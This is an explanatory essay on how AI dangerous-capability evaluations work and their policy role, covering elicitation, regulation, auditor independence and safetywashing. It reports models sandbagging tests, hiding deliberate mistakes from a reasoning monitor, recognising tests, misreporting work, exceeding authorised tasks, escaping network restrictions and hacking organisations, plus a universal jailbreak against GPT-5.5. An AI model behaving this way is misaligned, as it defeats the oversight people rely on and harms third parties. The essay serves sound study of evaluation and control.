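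How much evaluators can learn from a test depends on how well it elicits a model's skills. Suppose, as a made-up example, that evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. Their test reveals the skill 90% of the time if the model has it, and never gives a false alarm. If the test reveals the skill, they know the model has it. If it doesn't, the chance that the model has the skill falls to about 9%. With a test that reveals the skill in only half of the models that have it, the same result would lower the chance only to 33%.

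A pass can also mislead when a model succeeds in a way that the evaluators did not intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable released model, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but broke into the target through a different one that it recalled from its training. The score may therefore overstate how well Astra would exploit flaws that were not in its training data.

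### What 60 failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all of 60 independent attempts. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If all 60 attempts at an attack fail, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 5%. That may still be unsafe, because at a success rate of 4.9%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so evaluators would need about 3,000 failures in a row to bring it down to 0.1%.

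The attempts also have to be independent. Evaluators might get 60 attempts by running 12 tasks five times each. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, they have only 12 independent results, and the upper bound rises to 22%.

Even a correct bound applies only to tasks like the ones in the test, and only if the model is elicited in the same way and is trying to succeed. If there is a 10% chance that the model recognised the test and failed on purpose, running the test another 600 times won't reduce that chance.

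The security company Irregular tested Astra on seven challenges in its hardest category, and Astra solved none of them. By the same formula, Astra might still be able to solve up to 35% of similar challenges. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Yet when OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser with strong protections, Astra found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack. The targets may have differed in difficulty, but someone who relied only on Irregular's results could have underestimated Astra.

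### Why elicitation helps both sides

When a model fails a test, the result is weak evidence that it lacks the ability unless evaluators have tried hard to make it succeed, a process called elicitation. The most demanding standard that Goemans and colleagues describe includes improving prompts, tools, agent software and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. They also suggest watching the leaderboards of public benchmarks, including SWE-bench, for new techniques. Teams improving a commercial product do much the same. If safety evaluators find a better way to make a model search for software flaws, the company can use it in the product, and attackers can copy it if the evaluators publish it.

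Some kinds of elicitation mostly help safety. OpenAI runs certain tests on a version of the model without the usual refusals, and on others it counts each refusal as a correct answer. One test has 60 questions about the practical knowledge involved in making biological weapons, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Counting refusals as correct probably overstates Astra's knowledge, but it prevents safety training from hiding a dangerous ability, and it doesn't make the model any more useful to customers.

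General agent software is more likely to help capabilities, but companies already have commercial reasons to improve it. For the browser attack, OpenAI used its standard Codex program at a very high effort setting, with up to 64 helper agents, so the safety test benefited from product work rather than the reverse. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart guessed that later models might need less specialized software, but the large differences between Claude Code and Codex in *Singularity-Bench* show that the choice of program still matters for some models.

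As with graders, a safety funder's money probably does more good when spent on methods that customers have little reason to pay for, such as ways to elicit a model's ability to design pathogens or attack infrastructure. Evaluators would need to keep some of those methods private.

A safety margin can partly replace better elicitation. If evaluators suspect that attackers could get twice the measured score, they can set the threshold at half the score they consider dangerous. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds partly because a state might have private data on software flaws that no evaluator can use for fine-tuning. With a lower threshold, the company will also restrict some models that aren't dangerous.

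### When a model knows that it is in a test

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on evaluations, but later work makes this less certain.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a period when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to make its o3 model more capable, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though OpenAI wasn't training it on such tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, but on both kinds of test o3 reasoned more often about how it might be graded or monitored. Schoen and colleagues had already found in 2025 that o3's awareness of being tested affects how often it misbehaves.

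In one scenario, which resembles a release decision, the model takes a quiz and learns that a high score will block its deployment. The released version of o3 sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in 10.8% of attempts, up from 1.7% at the end of the capability training. Sandbagging at random in a tenth of attempts would lower a true score of 50% only to about 45%. A model that sandbagged consistently on dangerous tasks would be a much bigger problem.

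In another scenario, o3 could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Later training cut its rate of misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its rate of written reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether it had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 serious unauthorised actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, but Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of the tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model expressed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unexpressed awareness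 might.

Outside testers at Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. The model expressed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of runs at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. The testers concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection as well, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it deliberately underperformed in its real safety tests. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to.

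A model's awareness that it is being tested does little to weaken evidence of ability. A model that writes a working attack in a test can write attacks, even if it knows it is being tested. Awareness does more to weaken the evidence from failures and good behaviour, and it makes even bad behaviour harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. It often considered that the setting might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the setting is fake, the 12% rate overstates the danger.

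Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions can make sandbagging harder to sustain. Barnett and Thiergart object that this works only where people already have solutions to train on, which excludes abilities beyond human level. More realistic tests are another remedy, and they seem to help safety more than capabilities, since customers gain little directly from a test that the model can't recognise.

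### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules. It is sensible to act when a danger can't be ruled out, rather than wait for proof, because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability.

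OpenAI suspected that memorised flaws had inflated the perfect ExploitBench score, so it then built a similar test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to attack the browser and an operating system without hints. It had a working browser attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that the test version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the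 precautions may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

Test results led to this designation, and better evaluation methods made it more convincing. Testing the model on new flaws addressed the concern that it was relying on memorisation, and experts caught a mistake in the browser test that an automatic grader might have missed.

The Hugging Face incident had more influence on the safeguards. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards to secure its systems. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation where the incident happened, adding a tempting target outside the task. Sol went after that target in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

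After the designation, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was safe because it lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, so it had to argue that its safeguards work and that Astra behaves well. When tested with requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for Sol. Because it did not refuse the other 8.5%, the argument also depends on filters, monitoring and restricted access, each of which needs its own tests.

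### Biological and chemical thresholds

The decision on Astra's biological abilities relied more on failed tests. OpenAI has treated Astra as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level at which a model could help a novice create a known threat. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests, though it exceeded one of them only after the correction for refusals. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy and calls the classification precautionary.

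A model reaches the Critical level if it can help experts create new threats or can do the whole job without people. None of OpenAI's four tests put Astra at that level, so OpenAI kept the High safeguards and added none for Critical. The tests use laboratory data to measure skills that biological design might require. In one, Astra had to predict which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, and its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI describes this threshold as preliminary. It set the number after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and surveying different experts might have led to a different one.

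OpenAI is also retiring two older tests. In one, early versions of the model could tell from a software setting's name that exactly one of the five candidate proteins was correct. No incident influenced the biological decision, so its quality depends almost entirely on the quality of the tests.

Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them.

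### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's tests had an even larger effect on the next version. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped a planned October release after internal testing. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse on two safety evaluations. The original Wall Street Journal report did not name them, so outsiders can't judge how good the methods were.

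According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Greater persistence would probably raise a model's score on a test of long tasks, but OpenAI needed tests of behaviour to see the risk that came with it.

An incident on 20 September may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A different OpenAI model got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped its most capable models from using tools until it had better safeguards. The tests gave OpenAI a specific reason to shelve Astra, but an October release might have been difficult even without them.

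### Anthropic's pause and the danger of testing

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about delays at the company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes a narrower step. It says the company postponed some launches because its safeguards weren't strong enough to prevent misuse.

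Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no particular safety or security risk had caused it. The decision on launches must have involved some judgement of how well the safeguards work, but neither the essay nor the press coverage names a test. Both refer to a broader worry that safety work is falling behind, which the summer's incidents had made more urgent.

Several of those incidents, listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, happened during evaluations. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test of its cyber skills. Meta's Muse reached the internet and hacked another company because of a configuration error in a test by Irregular. Tests of dangerous abilities can therefore cause the harm they are meant to warn about, and anyone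 who funds them has to take that risk into account. Research on containing such tests reduces the risk and gives developers little that would make a model more capable. For example, the updated version of the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident keeps agents offline throughout.

Tests before release also come too late for some dangers. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful misaligned model could cause a catastrophe during training or while a company uses it internally. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* describes a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI now runs alignment tests on Astra models before its own staff can use them as coding agents, and a bad result can block that use.

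## Whether evaluations strengthen regulation or shield developers

In each of these cases the developer made the final decision on release, and no law specified which test result should prevent it. Governments have begun to write evaluation into law, and some people in AI safety think good tests will help governments bind developers. Others think tests mostly help developers reassure people while continuing as before.

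### What a rule needs from a test

A legislator who wants to restrict dangerous models has to define which models count. "A model that solves more than 30% of these 100 challenges" is easier to enforce than "a model that can seriously help a hacker", because somebody else can run the challenges and check, while the developer and the regulator can argue indefinitely about what counts as serious help. But the rule must also specify how testers run the model. GLM 5.3 scored much higher on *Singularity-Bench* in one agent program than in another, so a legal limit between the two scores would cover it only if testers used the program in which it scored higher.

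The regulator also has to be able to defend the result in court. Suppose a model solves 34 of the 100 challenges. The standard error is almost 5 points, so the developer can argue that the model's true rate is below 30% and that it scored higher by chance. The model would have to solve about 39 challenges for the regulator to rule that out with 95% confidence. With 1,000 challenges, a score of 34% would be enough.

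Existing laws mostly avoid this problem by using other triggers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois passed the third such state law, after California and New York, and it closely follows their definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires independent assessment in certain situations (Koivula and Tlaie, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, 2025).

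| Law or code | What it requires on evaluation | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers a year later |
| EU code of practice | Signatories must also use outside evaluators in certain situations | Published in July 2025; signing is optional |
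| California SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties to disclose | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

These laws require companies to conduct or disclose evaluations, but none sets a score that a model must stay below. Computing power is easy to define and to check in a company's records, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. For instance, better agent software made GPT-4 Turbo far more successful at exploiting memory flaws without any further training. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that without trustworthy evaluations, much safety policy is poorly targeted, likely to stall progress, and easy to attack politically.

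Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers report. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from its own internal use of a model. It must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially changed model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315's audit as a step from transparency to verification, because the state no longer relies only on documents the developer wrote.

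Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as a compliance audit, which checks whether a company kept to its obligations. Many of those obligations come from the company's own framework, so a company with a lax framework would pass easily. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $3 million in about half an hour, so the law will probably work more through embarrassment than through fines.

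### Whether evaluations matter without rules

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026) argues that evaluation work does harm and perhaps ought to stop. It criticises METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Gabriel Alfour evidently wrote the essay, since it refers to his *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) as the author's own article. Alfour advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and he recommends it to funders as an alternative.

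Alfour first argues that evaluations matter only if regulations require external audits and action when results are concerning. Apollo assumed both in its published theory of how its work reduces risk, but Alfour says no such regulation exists. He also thinks evaluation work draws people and money away from the effort to get one.

Several readers replied that regulations do exist, and listed the EU's AI Act and the laws of California, New York, Texas and South Korea. They have a point about audits, at least for companies that sign the EU code, and Illinois has since gone further. Alfour is closer to the truth about acting on bad results, because the American laws in the table don't require a developer to hold back a model that gets one. The AI Act comes closest, because it allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself and then demand further safeguards or the model's withdrawal,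 though it doesn't require the Commission to do so.

Other readers thought evaluations make regulation easier to pass, because legislators find it hard to pass a rule when nobody knows how to carry it out. The alternative, creating a broad agency that works out the details later, takes more political will. If competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to require what companies now do voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of the TÜV system, which now inspects cars and medical devices. It grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect steam boilers after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865.

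The recent laws only partly support this argument. Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany used computing power to decide which models to cover, rather than wait for a validated test of dangerous abilities. One reader said that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting laws passed, but gave no example. Tests seem more important for enforcement, which depends on having evaluators to do the work. Illinois will need people to carry out its audits from 2028, and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that California has passed two laws, one on standards for the organisations that verify AI systems and another that creates a registry of evaluators.

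Alfour gives no figures for how much money or talent evaluations divert from advocacy. Some evaluation researchers would make poor lobbyists. Funders can move money more easily than researchers can change careers, so his complaint is stronger when he directs it at funders.

### Whether a test has ever stopped a release

Alfour wrote that, as far as he knew, no external evaluation had ever forced a company to do anything, and that he believed no model had been "blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment". If the second statement covers a company's own tests, it was already wrong, since Anthropic, for example, had released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections as a precaution.

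The claim holds up better if he meant only outside evaluators, because OpenAI itself chose to restrict GPT-6 Astra and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, largely based on its own tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a harder case. In April 2026, after Alfour's essay, the AI Security Institute found that it was the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Anthropic had withheld Mythos, a model with similar hacking ability, from the public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and relied on safeguards that block dangerous requests from ordinary users.

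The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general technique for getting round such safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own campaigns with external testers confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for hacking. But the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

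An outside evaluation found a serious fault and, according to OpenAI, led to a repair before launch. That is more than one would expect from Alfour's argument. But nobody could make OpenAI wait while the institute tested the repaired version, and six hours of expert work had been enough to defeat the earlier one. The institute needed time, access to the final version and a company obliged to wait more than it needed a better test.

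### Who has to prove what

Alfour's second claim is that evaluations move the burden of proof away from developers. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. He thinks a company that wants to keep developing AI despite this should have to prove beyond doubt that its work won't kill everyone. Evaluators instead assume that companies may continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. He adds that the AI Security Institute says its evaluations aren't comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to call any system "safe".

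One reader answered that evaluators didn't put the burden of proof on people who want AI regulated. In common-law countries people may generally do what no law forbids, so anyone who wants a new regulation has to persuade legislators first. The reader compared this with medicines in the United States, which companies could once sell without proving that they were safe or effective. By 1962 manufacturers had to prove both, but only after a public outcry over a disaster, and the requirement built on earlier regulation.

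This is a good answer to the charge that evaluators moved the burden of proof, but evaluators could still help keep it where it is. If governments get used to evaluators testing models and companies then releasing them, a demand for proof of safety may come to look extreme.

The same tests can also serve a stricter rule. Barnett and Thiergart, for instance, want developers to justify the assumptions behind their evaluations or stop. Alfour's standard of proof is harder to meet, because even a long run of failed attacks can't rule out a low success rate. No existing test could satisfy him, so in practice his rule amounts to the ban he openly supports. Whether to want a ban depends on how much risk is acceptable, and arguments about evaluation quality won't settle that.

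### How far evaluators depend on developers

The third claim is that evaluators lack independence. AI companies decide which models outsiders may test, when, and what they may say afterwards. Alfour quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive, Barnes, said that METR's work up to then had not provided meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal permission to raise an alarm. Alfour says insiders have told him they can't criticise companies publicly without losing access. He also lists staff at all three organisations who came from AI companies or left to join them.

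Alfour's readers disagreed most about the staff. One noted that people also move between Wall Street and the agencies that regulate it, since few others understand the work, and thought critics should judge evaluators by what they do. Another objected to Alfour citing the fact that an American official had shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive nine years earlier. Alfour replied that associations are still evidence, particularly when people have reasons to hide what they do. Associations do count for something, but a fear of losing access is much more direct evidence, even when the sources are anonymous.

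Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. Some have paid contracts with the firms they test, though METR takes no money from AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie add that an evaluator may depend on one regular client, hold shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. They say research on financial auditing shows that such incentives bias findings in management's favour.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl criticises a proposal from the nonprofit Fathom, under which developers could choose a licensed auditor and gain partial protection from legal liability. He compares paid AI auditors to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if one seemed likely to refuse the top rating. The government had certified those agencies too. Scholl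 doubts that the threat of punishment would keep auditors honest, and notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000.

The comparison is strongest where the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it. A regulator could weaken the auditor's incentive to please the developer by charging all developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. The auditors would still need access, and even the AI Security Institute, a publicly funded government body, has failed to get enough.

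In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without uniform rules, the balance of power between evaluators and companies is lopsided. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled who will pay the evaluators, how much access they will get or whom they will report to.

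CNBC also reports that OpenAI fired three employees soon afterwards for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, an evaluator who can't talk freely with a company's staff will miss things that no test would reveal.

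### Leicht's political weaknesses

Leicht, who wrote before most of these laws existed, wants evaluations to succeed as a policy tool. He worries that the field is politically vulnerable, regardless of the technical quality of its work.

Leicht is also concerned that the same donors often fund evaluators and the policy groups that want to make evaluation compulsory. This lets opponents say that safety advocates are lobbying for their friends' income. Leicht thinks SB 1047, a California AI bill, lost support because Dan Hendrycks was involved in both the bill and an evaluation company, although Hendrycks later resolved the conflict. Leicht suggests using less mission-driven, for-profit evaluators that work for governments and civil society. Scholl's warning applies less to this arrangement than to Fathom's, because developers would not be the customers.

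He also thinks evaluators have little incentive to measure carefully how often a model misbehaves, because "Model could deceive its users" makes almost as good a headline if the model does so in 1% of tests as in 50%. Developers can benefit commercially from a frightening result too, since it suggests a powerful product.

Evaluation results can also support opposing interpretations, which Leicht calls the rabbit-duck problem, after the drawing that people can see as either animal. When Astra attacked targets outside its task in a simulation, a worried reader could conclude that the model attacks third parties, while a sceptic could conclude that it had detected the exercise was fake. As long as both interpretations are possible, the two sides will struggle to agree on a legal threshold. Leicht recommends measuring how likely a model is to misbehave without prompting and how much harm its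 help would add in practice.

Leicht's last concern is that people will get used to not acting on evaluators' warnings. If a company releases a model despite reports of alarming abilities and no disaster follows, sceptics can cite that against the next warning. Leicht thinks evaluators should be calling for development to stop if their results show serious present danger, and shouldn't let people present the results as emergencies if they only show a trend. He wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, perhaps from a neutral body, and to be explicit about whether it concerns the model tested or later ones.

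This last point is less serious than it was, because companies now sometimes act on alarming results, as the restrictions on Astra show. The release of GPT-5.5 with unverified safeguards is still a good example of it. Under Leicht's proposal, the institute or someone else could have said "do not release until we have retested", and OpenAI would have had to publicly ignore a specific recommendation to release the model anyway.

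### The reassurance effect

A good evaluation result can speed up a release. It may persuade a cautious executive, a customer or a regulator, and under Fathom's proposal it would also reduce a company's legal exposure. Credible safety evidence is therefore worth money to a developer. Whether that is a problem depends on how good the test is and what the company would have done without it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A test catches a share *s* of dangerous models and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result,

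chance of danger = 0.2 × (1 − *s*) / (0.2 × (1 − *s*) + 0.8)

Suppose also that the company will release the model if this chance is below 10%, while the public, which would bear most of the harm, would accept only 2%.

| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Chance of danger after a clean result | Company releases? | Public would agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.1% | No | No |
| 60% | 9.1% | Yes | No |
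| 90% | 2.4% | Yes | No |
| 95% | 1.2% | Yes | Yes |

The harm comes from tests that catch between about 56% and 92% of dangerous models, because these tests are good enough to satisfy the company but not the public. A weaker test reassures nobody. With a stronger test, quicker release is desirable because safe models reach people who can use them.

This assumes that the company would have withheld the model if it had no test. Suppose it has 100 such models, 20 of them dangerous, and a test that catches 60% of the dangerous ones. If the company would otherwise have released all 100, the test stops 12 dangerous models and does no harm. If it would have released none, the test leads it to release 8 dangerous models along with the 80 safe ones. Companies now usually release models unless something stops them, so the first case is more common. A law that reversed the burden of proof, as Alfour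 wants, would make the second case the norm. Weak tests would then do more damage than they do now, so his rule would need better evaluations than today's.

A test can also reassure people too much if they overrate it. If people believe a test catches 95% of dangerous models but it catches only 60%, a model that passes is more than seven times as likely to be dangerous as they think. Redwood Research argues that something like this is happening with alignment assessments, which it considers less reliable than developers' published reports make them seem. The models probably know when they are being tested and might hide abilities on purpose. Evaluators can reduce false reassurance by saying how little a result shows, as Apollo did when it declined to treat Astra's good behaviour as substantial evidence.

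One of Alfour's readers went further and suggested that it is more cooperative to share mainly the facts that make people take AI risk seriously, because they will later wish someone had alarmed them sooner. The reader admitted that this kind of reasoning is not a solid basis for decisions. Sharing facts selectively would also undermine an evaluator's usefulness, because people couldn't trust warnings from an organisation known to withhold good news.

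There is little direct evidence of how large the reassurance effect is. Alfour says that in his experience people take evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent, but that is one campaigner's impression. OpenAI cited external testers' work when it released GPT-5.5, but it might have released the model without them.

### What better methods can and can't fix

Better methods can answer complaints about what a result means. Testing on more tasks makes a threshold easier to defend in court, and more realistic tests would settle some of the arguments about whether a model was only going along with the test scenario. The methods still need a lot of work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of a test, and the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said that evaluations are getting less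 accurate as AI systems become more complex.

Better evaluation methods don't give an evaluator the right to test the final version of a model, or oblige a company to wait for the result. Companies can grant both by contract, but they can also decline to renew the contract. Outsiders who test without permission also need legal protection. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), many speakers wanted "safe harbors", which would shield good-faith evaluators from legal action. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the workshop about getting models to reveal personal information from their training data and about stealing parts of a commercial model, research that can look like a crime without legal protection.

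Measuring a risk also doesn't settle how much of it is acceptable. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *The Standards Metaphor* that talking about AI evaluations as if they were standards can obscure important policy decisions. Choosing the 2% and 10% in the example above is such a decision, and the developer makes it if no legislature does.

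## What data can show about the balance between safety and capabilities

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure how safety relates to capability. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They examined whether what researchers call safety tests measure anything besides how capable a model is.

A small invented table is enough to show the method. Five models take two capability tests and two safety tests:

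| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Ethics questions | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −2.15 | 45 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.50 | 52 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 55 | −0.29 | 63 | 85 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 1.08 | 60 | 55 |
| E | 60 | 75 | 1.87 | 71 | 60 |

Ren and colleagues start by rescaling each capability test so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Model A scored 20 in mathematics, where the average is 40 and the standard deviation is about 14.1, so its rescaled score is −1.41. Its rescaled knowledge score is −1.63. They then look for the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most, which statisticians call the first principal component. With only two tests that rise together, the weights are always equal:

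capability score = (rescaled mathematics + rescaled knowledge) / √2

Finally, they rank the models by capability score and by each safety test, and compare the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. On the ethics questions only C and D change places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. On jailbreaks Σ*d*² is 22 and the correlation is −0.1. A developer could probably raise its ethics score, though not its jailbreak score, just by training a larger model, and then advertise the higher ethics score as safety progress.

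The real study used 12 capability tests and 26 chat models, and the first component captured about 71% of the variation in scores. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. In these results, a higher score on a safety test always means a safer model:

| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
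|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
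| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.88 |

They concluded that around half of the safety tests largely track capability. On WMDP, in the last row, a model counts as safer when it knows less, so the correlation with capability is negative. At −0.88, it is about as strong as the correlation for ETHICS. Nobody could present a more capable model as progress on WMDP, but the test measures little that is separate from capability.

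Whether a measure of calibration tracks accuracy can depend on the scoring rule alone. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also penalises wrong answers, even when the model is well calibrated. A model that gives every answer with 70% confidence and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.21. An overconfident model that gives every answer with 100% confidence and gets 95% right has a score of 0.05, which is better because lower scores are better.

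### What later studies found

Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found a similar pattern. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results held for models from before and after October 2024.

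Their clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may reason badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed better with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

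Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so both kinds of test measure something that a general capability score would miss. But Desai and colleagues also found that the results of two tests were more likely to agree if an AI model graded both than if both were meant to measure the same thing. Some low correlations between safety and capability may therefore exist only because the tests used different kinds of grader.

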